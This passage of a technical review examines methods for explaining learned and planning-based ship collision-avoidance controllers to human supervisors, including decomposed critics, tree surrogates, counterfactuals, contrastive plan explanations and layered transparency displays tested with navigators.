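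None of this would have satisfied the three officers in trial 3, who wanted to talk to the other vessels rather than to their own system. An autonomous ship might one day do this for them. *Project Tests Interoperability Between Uncrewed & Conventional Maritime Platforms* (James, 2025) reports on trials off Plymouth and Portsmouth in which the company Marine AI and Britain's Defence and Security Accelerator are exploring natural-language communication between uncrewed and crewed vessels. Until a system can reach an agreement with another ship and use it in planning, the supervisor has to call the other ship within the same minute, and then take control to carry out what was agreed.

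## Explaining ship controllers that learned their behaviour

The planner that Jose and colleagues explained scores every candidate manoeuvre, so a program can look up why the planner rejected a port turn. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) keeps no such scores. Researchers have instead tried to show which ship or measurement influenced an action, or what change in the situation would have led to a different one. These explanations can help a supervisor, but none of them yet shows why the controller chose one manoeuvre rather than another.

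### Why there are no costs to read

The people who train a learned controller specify what they want from it in a reward function. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that brings a vessel alongside a quay in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. Its reward function has terms for approaching the berth, lining up with it and staying clear of obstacles.

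But the reward function is used only during training. Over about six million trial steps, the training program adjusted a neural network until its actions earned high rewards. The finished network takes in nine numbers, such as the vessel's speed and its distance from the berth, and outputs five settings for three thrusters. It computes these settings using about 166,000 weights, none of which stands for safety or distance. The network never simulates an alternative manoeuvre, so it has no record of why that manoeuvre would be worse.

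### A danger value for each ship

In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) design a collision-avoidance controller so that part of its evaluation is readable. They train two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor sets the rudder every five seconds, up to 5 degrees to either side. The critic estimates the Q-value, which is how much reward the ship will collect from now on if it takes a given action. The ship earns reward for heading towards its waypoint and loses reward when another vessel enters an area around the ship. For the 340-metre ship in the simulations, this area extends about 2.2 km ahead, 1.1 km to starboard, and 0.5 km to port and astern.

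An ordinary critic produces one figure for the whole situation. This one adds up separate figures:

Q = Q(waypoint) + Q(ship 1) + Q(ship 2) + …

Each ship's term depends only on the rudder action and that ship's own data, including its position, relative speed, CPA and TCPA. After training, a strongly negative term means that the critic rates that ship as dangerous. Yoshioka and Hashimoto trained the controller with up to six other ships on or near collision courses. In the simulated encounters they present, the controller kept all the other ships out of the area.

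These values show which ships are dangerous, but a supervisor may want to know which one the ship is turning for. Yoshioka and Hashimoto tried two ways of finding out. The first compares the Q-values of the chosen rudder angle with those of keeping the rudder straight. In one encounter, the ship turned right after 600 seconds, which improved the collision terms. At 750 seconds it turned left, which improved the waypoint term but increased the danger of collision, so the second turn was meant to get the ship back on course. This comparison is a small contrastive explanation, with the turn as the fact and steering straight as the foil.

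The second way uses attention weights, which set how much each ship's data counts in the actor's calculation. The weights always add up to 1, so some ship gets a high weight even when none is a threat. In the same encounter, an overtaking ship received nearly all the weight after all danger had passed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiply each weight by the ship's danger value.

Both measures rose at about 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds. Yoshioka and Hashimoto say that experts should help evaluate them further. An expert could say which ship a navigator would have turned for, but not which ship the network turned for. A more direct test would delete one ship at a time from the input and check whether the rudder angle changes. With six ships, this takes only six extra runs of the actor.

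In *説明可能な避航操船AIの開発*, a Japanese poster on the project, Yoshioka gives a later formula that multiplies each ship's attention weight by how much better the chosen action is for that ship than the worst possible action. In the poster's example, the controller rates two ships as dangerous, one oncoming and one crossing from the right, and the formula attributes the starboard turn to the crossing ship. A supervisor would then know which vessel to keep watching. But the foil is now the worst available rudder angle, which no supervisor would have in mind.

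The headline of Osaka Metropolitan University's *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025) greatly overstates the research. In the text, Hashimoto says only "I think we can earn the trust of maritime workers". Yoshioka and Hashimoto tested the method in simulations, without mariners, and the poster lists an evaluation by mariners as future work.

### Comparing two rudder orders

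The critic can evaluate any rudder angle, so a designer could compare the chosen one with the supervisor's alternative. The numbers below are invented.

| Term | Starboard rudder (fact) | Port rudder (foil) | Advantage of starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship crossing from the right | −1.00 | −1.30 | 0.30 |
| Oncoming ship | −0.60 | −0.55 | −0.05 |
| Waypoint | 8.00 | 8.02 | −0.02 |
| Total | 6.40 | 6.17 | 0.23 |

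The explanation could read, "Turning to starboard rather than port mainly reduces the danger from the ship crossing from the right." The designer would still have to translate 0.30 into a measure navigators use, such as CPA, as with the costs in Jose and colleagues' method.

The Q-value is calculated for a ship that applies port rudder for five seconds and then does whatever the controller would normally do, whereas the supervisor means a port turn that lasts for minutes. The critic also discounts the future by 2% per five-second step, so a penalty ten minutes away counts only about 9% as much as an immediate one. A mild value can therefore mean either that a ship is harmless or that it is still far off.

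The critic also evaluates each ship without data on the others. If one ship is dangerous only because another blocks the way round it, no single term can represent this. An explanation based on the reward function cannot include the COLREGs rules either, because the function has no term for them. In the head-on encounter described at the beginning, one of these rules was the main reason to reject the port turn.

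Finally, the actor steers the ship, and it may not choose the action the critic rates highest. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, but also towards small, smooth rudder movements. If the actor chose starboard rudder but the critic gave port rudder a higher total, the critic's values could not explain the choice. A display should check for this before showing a reason.

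### A readable copy of the controller

Another approach keeps the trained controller unchanged and builds a simpler model that imitates it, called a surrogate. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) does this for the docking controller. A linear model tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether the berth is more than 50 metres ahead. The results lead to one of many endpoints, called leaves. Each leaf has a separate formula for each thruster setting, which calculates the setting as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

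To build the tree, a program records what the controller does in many situations. It then tries splitting the records in two at various values of each input, fits a weighted sum to each half, and keeps the split that gives the smallest error. It repeats this on the resulting groups until the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves. The program never revises a split, so it can miss a good split that only becomes available after a poor one.

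The first tree had 681 leaves. For the later paper, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues made the program split first on the vessel's position and heading, then on the nearest obstacle, and finally on speed. This produced a more accurate tree with 312 leaves, which is still too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

The tree runs alongside the controller and shows how much each input contributed to an action. Suppose the formula in the current leaf sets a thruster's force to 2 × distance − 3 × speed + 5, and the distance is 10 and the speed is 4. Distance then contributes 20 and speed contributes −12. Dividing each contribution by the sum of their absolute values, 32, gives distance a share of 62.5% and speed a share of −37.5%.

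This calculation leaves out the constant and all the questions that led to the leaf, so a leaf that contains only a constant has no explanation. It also assigns no contribution to an input whose value is zero. For example, when the vessel is perfectly lined up with the berth, its heading error is zero, so the explanation omits heading as a reason for going straight in.

Gjærum and colleagues designed a display for operators that groups the inputs into distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading, but they have not tested it on operators. A supervisor who read that obstacles had the largest share would know what the controller was responding to, but not what was wrong with another manoeuvre. The tree cannot show this because it imitates only the actions the controller takes and has no scores for the ones it rejects.

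A surrogate could instead imitate a trained system's scores (Q-values), as the trees do in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* (Green and Sheppard, 2024). Such a tree could compare two actions, but the reservations about the critic's own values would also apply to it.

### How faithful is the copy?

An explanation taken from the tree describes the tree, so its validity depends on how similar the tree is to the controller (Gjærum, 2023). Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues measured this similarity, called fidelity, in four ways.

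The simplest way to check how closely a tree matches the controller is to give both the same input and compare their outputs. The average error in the first thruster's force was 9.3% of the thruster's range with the 681-leaf tree and 2.1% with the 312-leaf tree. But different thruster settings can move a vessel in the same way, and the angle of an idle thruster makes no difference, so the researchers also compared the total force and turning moment on the vessel.

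They also let the tree steer, and compared its path and rewards with the controller's. In the first paper, the ship hit the harbour's edge about 3% more often when the tree steered than when the controller did. The controller still steers better, but a tree that steered well enough could replace it, and the explanations would then be exact.

All four measures compare behaviour, but the explanation uses the weights inside a leaf. Two models can behave alike and have different weights, especially when inputs change together. As a vessel approaches the quay, its distances from the berth and from the nearest obstacle both shrink. A tree could put most of the weight on either distance and produce nearly the same thrust. To test the explanation, a researcher could change one input slightly, run the real controller again, and check whether its output changes as much as the tree's weight implies.

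The first tree differed most from the controller in runs where the controller failed. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that the tree may have had too little data from such situations or too few leaves to describe them, or that the controller may never have learned a proper strategy for them. The explanations were therefore least reliable when a supervisor would most need to intervene. The researchers point out that disagreement between the tree and the controller could trigger an alarm. Such an alarm might help a supervisor more than the explanation would, provided that it did not also sound in many harmless situations.

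### What would have changed the action

In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) used the 312-leaf tree to generate counterfactual explanations. The program starts from the leaf that covers the present situation and works outwards through the tree. In each leaf, it searches for a situation that leads to a very different action but differs from the present one as little as possible and in few inputs.

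The program then gives that situation to the real controller and reports the controller's action instead of the tree's. The statement "in that situation, the controller would have done this" is therefore true even if the tree is inaccurate. The whole process took 0.036 seconds on average for the docking vessel.

A user can also ask why the controller did not take a particular action, which is closer to what a supervisor would ask. The program then looks for the nearest situation in which the controller's action would be as close as possible to the requested one. (The printed formula has the wrong sign and would push the action away from the request.) An answer at sea might be, "The ship would have turned to port if the ferry had been a mile further north." The supervisor could check the ferry's position on the radar, but still would not know why turning to port is worse now.

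The tree can affect the user's answer. If it is inaccurate, the controller may not actually take the requested action in the new situation. The search also assumes that neighbouring leaves cover similar situations, but two almost identical situations can fall on opposite sides of the tree's first question. The program would then reach the almost identical situation last, and might already have reported a larger change than necessary.

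Some of the counterfactual situations it finds are physically impossible. Gjærum and colleagues show this with a pendulum whose position the controller receives as two coordinates. Changing only one coordinate nearly always moves the tip off the circle it swings on. Describing the position as an angle solved the problem, but they expect a similar fix to be much harder for the docking vessel. Counterfactuals for Yoshioka and Hashimoto's controller would have the same problem, since its inputs include each ship's position, speed and CPA. Changing only the CPA would describe an encounter that cannot occur.

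Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, explain a controller without a surrogate and avoid many unrealistic situations. Their wheeled robot steers by 180 laser distance readings. Their program places imaginary circles and rectangles around the robot, calculates what the laser would measure, and gives the result to the controller. It keeps and recombines the best arrangements until the controller's action falls within a range the user has chosen, such as reversing. The program produced recognisable obstacles, whereas an existing method that changed the readings directly produced noise. Remman and Lekkas also used cardboard boxes to recreate such scenes around a real robot.

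For a ship, the program could move a whole vessel and recalculate its distance, CPA and TCPA, so that these values were always consistent. The search tries up to 100 arrangements in each of up to 100 rounds, so a designer would have to make sure it finished well within the minute the supervisor has.

### From an action to a manoeuvre

All these methods explain a single rudder or thruster command, but a supervisor judges a manoeuvre that lasts several minutes. To explain the whole manoeuvre, one could simulate the encounter twice, once with the controller steering and once with the supervisor's alternative, and add up each part of the reward along each track. This would give a table much like the one Jose and colleagues' planner produces, along with CPA distances.

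This comparison would show which manoeuvre scores higher by the standards the controller was trained on, and sometimes that would be the supervisor's alternative. It would not show why the network chose its action. A supervisor might not mind that, since their decision depends on which manoeuvre is better, but an engineer looking for a fault in the network would still need the other methods.

Some newer controllers may have no reward function to break down. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Experienced captains vs. conventional AI* (2026) describes a system that learns navigation in the Seto Inland Sea from experienced captains. If a controller learns only by copying captains' routes, it has no such function, and its designers would have to compare manoeuvres by another standard, such as CPA distances and the COLREGs.

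## Contrastive explanations tested on other planners and robots

Outside shipping, researchers have built contrastive explanations for warehouse robots, rescue teams and other software that plans or pursues goals. The most encouraging result comes from a trial by Schneider and colleagues, in which people who had such explanations resolved about twice as many errors in robots' rescue plans. But they were no better at judging whether the final plan was correct, which is closer to a ship supervisor's task. The other trials mainly measured satisfaction, preference or trust, and their participants were volunteers, students and online respondents rather than trained supervisors.

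### Running the planner again

Jose and colleagues take their foils from the manoeuvres the ship's planner has already scored, so a supervisor who asks about any other manoeuvre gets no proper answer. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, avoid this limit by running the planner again. Their program turns the user's question into a restriction on the planning problem, and the planner looks for the best plan that obeys it.

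In one example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry must deliver two pallets to shelves, which a robot has to set up first. In the planner's solution, which takes 20 minutes, Jerry carries both pallets. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. The program adds a new fact to the problem, "Tom has loaded the second pallet", changes the loading action so that performing it makes this fact true, and adds the fact to the goals. The planner can then reach its goals only if Tom loads the pallet.

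The new plan takes 23.5 minutes. The program checks that it is valid for the original problem and shows the two plans side by side, using colours to mark actions that were added, removed or rescheduled. The user only has to supply a fragment of an alternative, and the planner works out the rest.

But the user still has to find the reason for the delay. In the new plan, Jerry waits for 11 minutes beside a shelf that Tom needs, because each shelf has room for one robot. The screen shows this gap in Jerry's schedule but doesn't identify it as the cause. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) proposes that the robot also classify the differences between two plans, for example by which plan is shorter or safer, and put them into a narrative.

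### Asking a ship's planner to wait

Replanning could answer questions about timing at sea. Suppose the supervisor in the head-on encounter described at the beginning asks why the ship should turn in one minute rather than in four. The planner would then have to keep the ship on its course for four minutes before choosing a manoeuvre. A 30-degree turn at that point would give a CPA of only about 0.4 miles, and reaching the 0.7 miles of the original proposal would take a turn of about 45 degrees. The explanation could read, "If the ship waits four minutes, it will need to turn 45 degrees instead of 30 to pass at the same distance."

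For this to work, engineers would have to let the Norwegian planner delay a manoeuvre, because all its candidate manoeuvres start immediately. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) continues the replanning approach for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, and a ship is such a system.

A restriction must also use the planner's own terms, so it could not express the radio agreement that three of the four officers in the ship study wanted.

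A plan can obey a restriction without serving the restriction's purpose. One example question is why Tom does not set up shelf 4. When required to include that action, the planner sent Tom to set up the shelf for no purpose and then continued much as before, and the plan took 23 minutes. Krarup and colleagues then required the action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, which took 29 minutes, Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and picked it up again. Similarly, a ship's planner that had to include a speed reduction might slow down for a few seconds and then make the same starboard turn.

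### What people ask about a plan

To decide which restrictions to support, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. The table groups their categories and adds a possible equivalent at sea.

| What the person asked | Questions | Possible equivalent at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Why do this, rather than not do it? | 75 | Why turn, rather than hold course? |
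| Why do this, rather than something else at this point? | 35 | Why turn to starboard, rather than slow down? |
| Why leave this out, rather than include it? | 17 | Why not slow down as well? |
| Why at this time or in this order? | 24 | Why turn now, rather than in four minutes? |
| Other questions | 17 | |

Krarup and colleagues conclude that 90% of the questions were contrastive. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanations for robots, cites several studies for the same view. The 90% figure depends on what counts as contrastive. In the largest group of questions, the foil is leaving the action out, and a person who asks "Why did the robot do that?" may not have had an alternative in mind.

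For a ship's display, the split between the groups is more useful than the total. Jose and colleagues always include the nominal route as a foil, which would answer the most common kind of question. One question in seven concerned time or order, which their fixed list cannot handle. But these questions came from lay people watching robots, and the AIM trials suggest that navigators may well ask about timing more often.

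### How long the second search takes

Krarup and colleagues measured the extra computation on 840 restricted problems. They made these by adding randomly generated questions to 12 standard planning problems about lifts, freight depots and the crew of a space station. For each of the 12, the median increase in planning time was less than four seconds. The largest increase from a single restriction was 117 seconds, and the largest decrease was 245 seconds.

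In 86 cases, about one in ten, the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was six minutes for the hardest problem and three for the others. The reported increases exclude these cases. Questions about omitting an action failed most often, 30 times out of 120, although they were also the kind people asked most. Krarup and colleagues suggest that some of the omitted actions may have been essential. A ship can always physically hold its course, so that cause of failure would be rarer at sea.

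A supervisor could tolerate a few extra seconds, but an answer that takes two minutes is useless if the turn starts in one. A ship's display would need a time limit on the planner's search, and something to show if the search reaches it. Showing the best alternative found so far would be risky, because an unfinished search is likely to make the alternative look worse than it is, which would favour the system's own proposal.

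The bias can also be in the opposite direction. On the harder problems, many of the restricted plans were better than the planner's original plan, because the restriction happened to steer the search towards a good solution.

For a planner like the Norwegian one, the search should be quick. If the restriction fixes what the ship does for the first four minutes, only 52 continuations remain, as many as the planner already scores every five seconds. The supervisor would spend most of the minute stating the question and reading the answer.

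### Twenty people and a warehouse plan

Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers, mostly engineers, software developers, academics and students, to imagine working in the warehouse. The volunteers questioned the plan until they were satisfied or no longer found the program useful. All could see the replanned version beside the original. For half, the program also coloured the differences and highlighted the costs. This group's median satisfaction was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others.

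Both groups received contrastive plans, so the trial shows the value of highlighting the differences but provides little evidence on whether contrastive explanations are better than other kinds or than none. The statistical test also makes the result look more certain than it is. The published figures imply well over a hundred independent observations, so the test probably counted each person's answers to separate questions as if they came from different people.

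The group with highlighting spent 24 minutes on average and asked five questions, or nearly five minutes per question. That includes studying a plan with a dozen or more steps, and a single turn by a ship is much simpler. Even so, a dialogue like this belongs in training, where an officer could try one restriction after another to learn how the planner behaves.

Nobody tested whether the volunteers could recognise a bad plan. Some asked in their comments for more of the logic behind the planner's choices, and one wanted the explanation "in the format of a sentence". Jose and colleagues' method could produce such a sentence by comparing the costs of the original and replanned manoeuvres.

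### Ideas that cannot work

*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) addresses why a restricted problem has no solution, which Krarup and colleagues do not explain. It uses a planning aid for a fire chief, who enters a few actions and their order, such as sending small engines and big engines to the same fire. If no workable plan contains them, the program looks for the smallest set of facts that would show the chief why. In this example, the missing fact is that the two types of engine cannot go out together.

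A ship's supervisor who wanted a larger turn to starboard could similarly learn that there is a shoal in the way. This answer corrects the supervisor's understanding of the situation, which a comparison of two costs may not do. But Valmeekam and colleagues assume that the program is given the chief's beliefs in advance. A collision-avoidance system would not have this information about a supervisor who has just walked up to the screen, so it could not identify which facts were new to them.

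### Reasons from a tree of goals

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) derives explanations without a second search. BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents are programs that select actions according to their goals and the conditions they have registered. The programmer arranges the goals in a tree, where some branches divide a goal into steps and others offer alternative ways to reach it, each with conditions.

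Winikoff's example is an agent that can get coffee from the kitchen, from a colleague's office or from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, which may be the agent's own or a colleague's. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had a card of its own;
- a staff card was available;
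- the colleague with the coffee machine was out;
- it prefers its own card to a borrowed one;
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why it got its own card rather than a colleague's, only two parts of the explanation remain: having a card and preferring to use it. The program finds the point in the tree where the fact and the foil diverge and drops the reasons that apply to both. It also drops the conditions for earlier steps, on the assumption that a user who found one of those steps surprising would have asked about it. That assumption is reasonable for someone who has watched from the start, but a standby supervisor has not seen the earlier steps.

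The method could suit a collision-avoidance system that first classifies an encounter and then selects a manoeuvre for that class. In the AIM trials, for example, there was disagreement over whether one ship was overtaking or crossing. If the navigator's preferred manoeuvre appeared only in the overtaking branch, the overtaking and crossing branches would separate at the classification, and the explanation would give the condition that led the system to treat the encounter as a crossing.

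The answer is less helpful when the choice rests on a preference. A supervisor who read "I prefer a starboard turn" would learn only that a programmer had ranked one turn above another. Winikoff notes that a programmer can add the effects behind each preference to the tree. A ship's system would need those effects.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the lengths of the full and contrastive explanations for every action and each of its possible foils. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length even as the full one grew. If this held at sea, contrastive explanations would not have to get longer as more ships joined the encounter.

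### Pancakes and rescue drones

Winikoff then tested the explanations online. Of the 161 people who responded, 104 remained after Winikoff excluded those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. The participants read about three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none.

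Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But people who received no explanation gave medians of 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation differed significantly from none. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suggests that an explanation can lower confidence if it is too long or complex. The contrastive explanations may therefore have done well mainly by avoiding this effect.

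People given contrastive explanations also reported better understanding in one of the six scenarios. With six tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. The contrastive group's ratings of the quality and level of detail of their explanations did not differ from those of the group given full explanations.

At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." The program had used tossing the pancake as the foil. Winikoff points out that participants may not have expected the robot to toss it, and that the explanation left out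 that the first side was cooked.

The other scenario has a similar problem. The drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low, so it headed for a charging station. Its contrastive explanation was that it could not charge yet because it was not at the station. A reader would more likely have wondered why it was not guiding the rescuer, but the reason, its low battery, appeared only in the full explanation.

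The same thing could easily happen on a ship's bridge if the system guesses the foil. Winikoff's remedy is to let the user state the foil, which three of the four officers in the ship study also wanted.

The trial provides little evidence about calibrated reliance. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so more trust counted as a success, and participants had no poor decisions to catch. They also read the descriptions at their own pace and had no responsibility for the outcome. An explanation that raised a ship supervisor's trust by half a point would be harmful whenever the proposed manoeuvre was wrong.

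A small study from Delft has the same weakness. For the bachelor's thesis *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, Wu (2024) asked 40 students to supervise a simulated firefighting robot. Half of them saw a chart of the factors behind each decision. The other half also saw how those factors would have had to differ for the robot to make the opposite decision. The thesis calls this a contrastive explanation, but in this report's terms it is counterfactual. The second group trusted the robot's abilities more (5.8 against 5.4 out of 7). They also overrode it less often, in 1.6% of cases against 6%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Wu suggests that they may have understood the robot better. They may equally have become less critical, and the thesis does not report which of the robot's decisions should have been overridden.

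### Finding errors in a rescue plan

Schneider and colleagues come closest to measuring what a supervisor needs, because they gave participants plans that contained errors. Their method, which builds a complete alternative plan around the user's question, covers which robot does each task, when it does so and what route it takes. They tested it with 22 people in six simulated rescue scenarios. (The paper's breakdown by gender adds up to 27, so the number is not quite certain.)

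Participants resolved 62.7% of the errors with contrastive explanations, compared with 29.5% in the comparison condition. This is a large difference in what people did rather than how they felt. It also fits how such explanations should work, since someone who asks why a robot is not doing a task and learns that the system considers it impossible can check whether the system has the right information about that robot.

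Yet participants did not become better at judging whether the final plan was correct (18.2% with the explanations, 22.7% in the comparison condition). Finding one error does not rule out others, and a comparison of two plans covers only the part of the problem the user asked about.

A supervisor who asks why a ship should not hold its course might learn from the answer that the system has misjudged another vessel's speed. The supervisor could not correct the data and wait for a new plan, as Schneider and colleagues' participants could, but would have good grounds to take over. If the answer reveals nothing wrong, the supervisor still has to decide whether the manoeuvre is safe, and the trial gives no reason to think the explanation would help with that decision. The trial also involved no approaching collision and had no professional rules by which participants could judge a plan.

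Professionals do bring such standards with them. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which air traffic controllers commented aloud while two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, managed a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft that the agents treated as relevant. Controllers saw that Hawk had marked an aircraft because a faster one was catching up with it, and one objected that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The display did not compare alternatives, but it gave the controllers enough information to conclude that the agent was too cautious. Some participants in the Storfjorden trials asked for a similar aid.

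## Showing the system's reasoning in layers: two experiments with navigators

Researchers in Norway have built displays that show a proposed manoeuvre first, then add layers showing how the collision-avoidance system assessed the traffic and what it detected. Two experiments tested displays of this kind on navigators, though neither tested contrastive explanations. In the first, navigators understood the system better but took longer when the display included its reasoning. In the second, navigators' awareness improved only partly, and they tended to make decisions passively.

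### From a task analysis to layers

The first experiment comes from *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), the doctoral thesis of Koen van de Merwe, who works for the classification society DNV. Van de Merwe began with a task analysis, which breaks a job into goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information needed for each decision. The analysis drew on the COLREGs and on observing and interviewing 11 navigators.

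The analysis listed what a supervisor might need to know about the system but did not determine how much to show or when. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues expected that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor, while showing single items might leave the supervisor's understanding incomplete.

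They sorted the list using a four-stage model of information processing that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. Designers use the model to decide which parts of a job to automate, but Van de Merwe used it to decide which information a system should disclose, and renamed the stages for collision avoidance in the slides *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023).

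| Stage in the 2000 model | Name for collision avoidance | In the encounter described at the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Condition detection | A ship four miles ahead is heading south at 12 knots |
| Information analysis | Condition analysis | The ships are meeting head-on and would pass only 0.2 miles apart |
| Decision selection | Action planning | The ship should turn 30 degrees to starboard in one minute |
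| Action implementation | Action control | The autopilot makes the turn |

The stages run from detection to action, and the layers present them in reverse order. Van de Merwe and colleagues reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, so the first layer shows its decision and planned action. The second layer adds the analysis behind the decision, and the third adds the data behind the analysis. The last stage has no layer of its own because the system is only carrying out its decision.

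Van de Merwe and colleagues use "transparency" more broadly than Jose and colleagues do, to cover why a system is acting as well as what it is doing and will do next. The second layer in Van de Merwe and colleagues' design therefore partly provides what Jose and colleagues call explainability. But it shows only the system's interpretation of the traffic, and the supervisor still has to work out how that leads to the manoeuvre.

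### Three displays for one encounter

The 2023 paper illustrates the layers on a radar screen, with the supervised ship in the centre and another ship meeting it head-on. The first display shows the planned track for the next 18 minutes in three six-minute steps. The letters "GW" mean that the ship intends to give way, and a panel on the left lists its current and next actions. The supervisor can therefore tell that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

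The second display colours the approaching ship red because its predicted CPA is too small, and labels it as a motor vessel in a head-on meeting. Another ship is orange because the system has to allow for it during the manoeuvre. A marking around the supervised ship shows where it can manoeuvre within the next six minutes. Tables beside the radar give more details about the other ships and show the factors the system considered when choosing a safe speed.

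The third display puts a green circle around every target, with a first classification of each, and reports the state of the ship's sensors.

The Storfjorden navigators had roughly the first of these displays, with fewer labels. Madsen and colleagues called their proposed route "minimal explainability". Three participants wanted the system to mark the ships it had taken into account, which the red and orange colours would do. But a ship without a colour may be one the system has classed as harmless or one it has not detected, and only the third display distinguishes the two. With its green circles, a supervisor who sees a fishing boat through the window but no circle for it on the screen knows that the system has missed it.

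Two navigators, one with 5 years' experience and one with 19, tried the displays in five traffic situations and described aloud what they saw. The researchers wanted to hear how the navigators thought the system would solve each encounter, rather than how they would have solved it themselves.

### Better understanding, but more slowly

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators, nearly five times as many as in Storfjorden, interpret what a collision-avoidance system showed them. The researchers created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity and used four levels of transparency to vary how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

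Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. At every level of transparency, complex traffic increased their workload and slowed their understanding. It also reduced their awareness, except that Level 2 awareness, which here included comprehension of the system's reasoning, did not decline when the display was more transparent.

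Part of this gain is almost guaranteed by the experiment's design, because navigators can more easily describe the system's reasoning when the screen shows it than when they have to infer it from the first layer alone. The result is still useful, because people can easily overlook or misread information on a crowded screen, especially in difficult traffic. It shows that navigators can take in this kind of information, but not that they use it to catch mistakes.

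The additional information may have left workload unchanged because the navigators could take the extra time they needed to understand it. If a turn were due to start in a minute, the same information might raise their workload, or they might skip some of it. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care when they apply transparency to time-critical systems.

If the reasoning takes ten seconds to read, the ships in the encounter described at the beginning would come only about 120 metres closer in that time, which hardly matters when they are four miles apart. But a supervisor with a one-minute warning would use a sixth of it reading.

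Even so, a supervisor who takes longer to understand the proposal may not take longer to decide. One who sees only the planned track may grasp within seconds that the ship is going to turn, then spend half a minute looking for the reason. Another who reads the reason at once would understand the proposal more slowly but might decide sooner. To find out, an experimenter would have to time both how long supervisors take to understand the proposal and how long they take to accept it or take over.

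### What counted as complex traffic

For the experiment in the 2023 paper, a navigator with five years' experience created 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator, including 12 without any risk of collision. Two independent navigators then checked whether the situations were realistic and whether they agreed on the type of encounter and on what the ship had to do.

In the simple situations, the supervised ship was free to turn in any direction, while in the complex ones, obstacles such as a buoy blocked some of its options. Many other ships could be nearby, but the supervised ship was in conflict with only one at a time, and it never had to give way to one vessel while standing on for another.

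If the 16 situations in the experiment followed the rules of the original 70, the encouraging result for level 2 awareness applies to a ship with little room to turn. It is unclear whether layers would help as much with two or three conflicting ships, which gave the Storfjorden navigators the most trouble. More ships would also put more labels on the screen.

The 70 situations also excluded bad weather and technical failures. This makes it hard to judge the third layer, whose main use is to show that a sensor has failed or that the system has overlooked something. In an experiment where the sensors always work, a table of their condition only gives the navigator more to read.

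### Understanding is not yet deciding

The thesis reports effects on situation awareness and task performance, but none on mental workload. One measure of performance got worse, as navigators took longer to understand the system when the display showed its reasoning.

*Public defense* (2024), the University of South-Eastern Norway's announcement of van de Merwe's thesis defence, goes further and lists among the results that transparency makes it easier for operators to decide whether to intervene. The ship experiment supports this only indirectly, because the navigators' task was to interpret the system's information.

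Other fields offer better support. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments and found that transparency was beneficial overall. The results were promising for people who respond to a system's proposals, as a ship's supervisor does, but they varied with the task, the kind of system, and how well the designers had integrated the additional information into the main display.

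*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* gives an example of this variation. In two experiments with control-room operators, transparency brought the expected benefits for automation that ran individual components of a plant. In a third, the automation ran whole procedures and had separate displays, and the benefits did not appear. A collision-avoidance system that plans and carries out a manoeuvre is closer to the automation in the third experiment. The separate displays may also have contributed to the lack of benefits, which would favour showing the layers of the system's reasoning on the radar or chart that the ship's supervisor already uses.

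### Freezing the simulator

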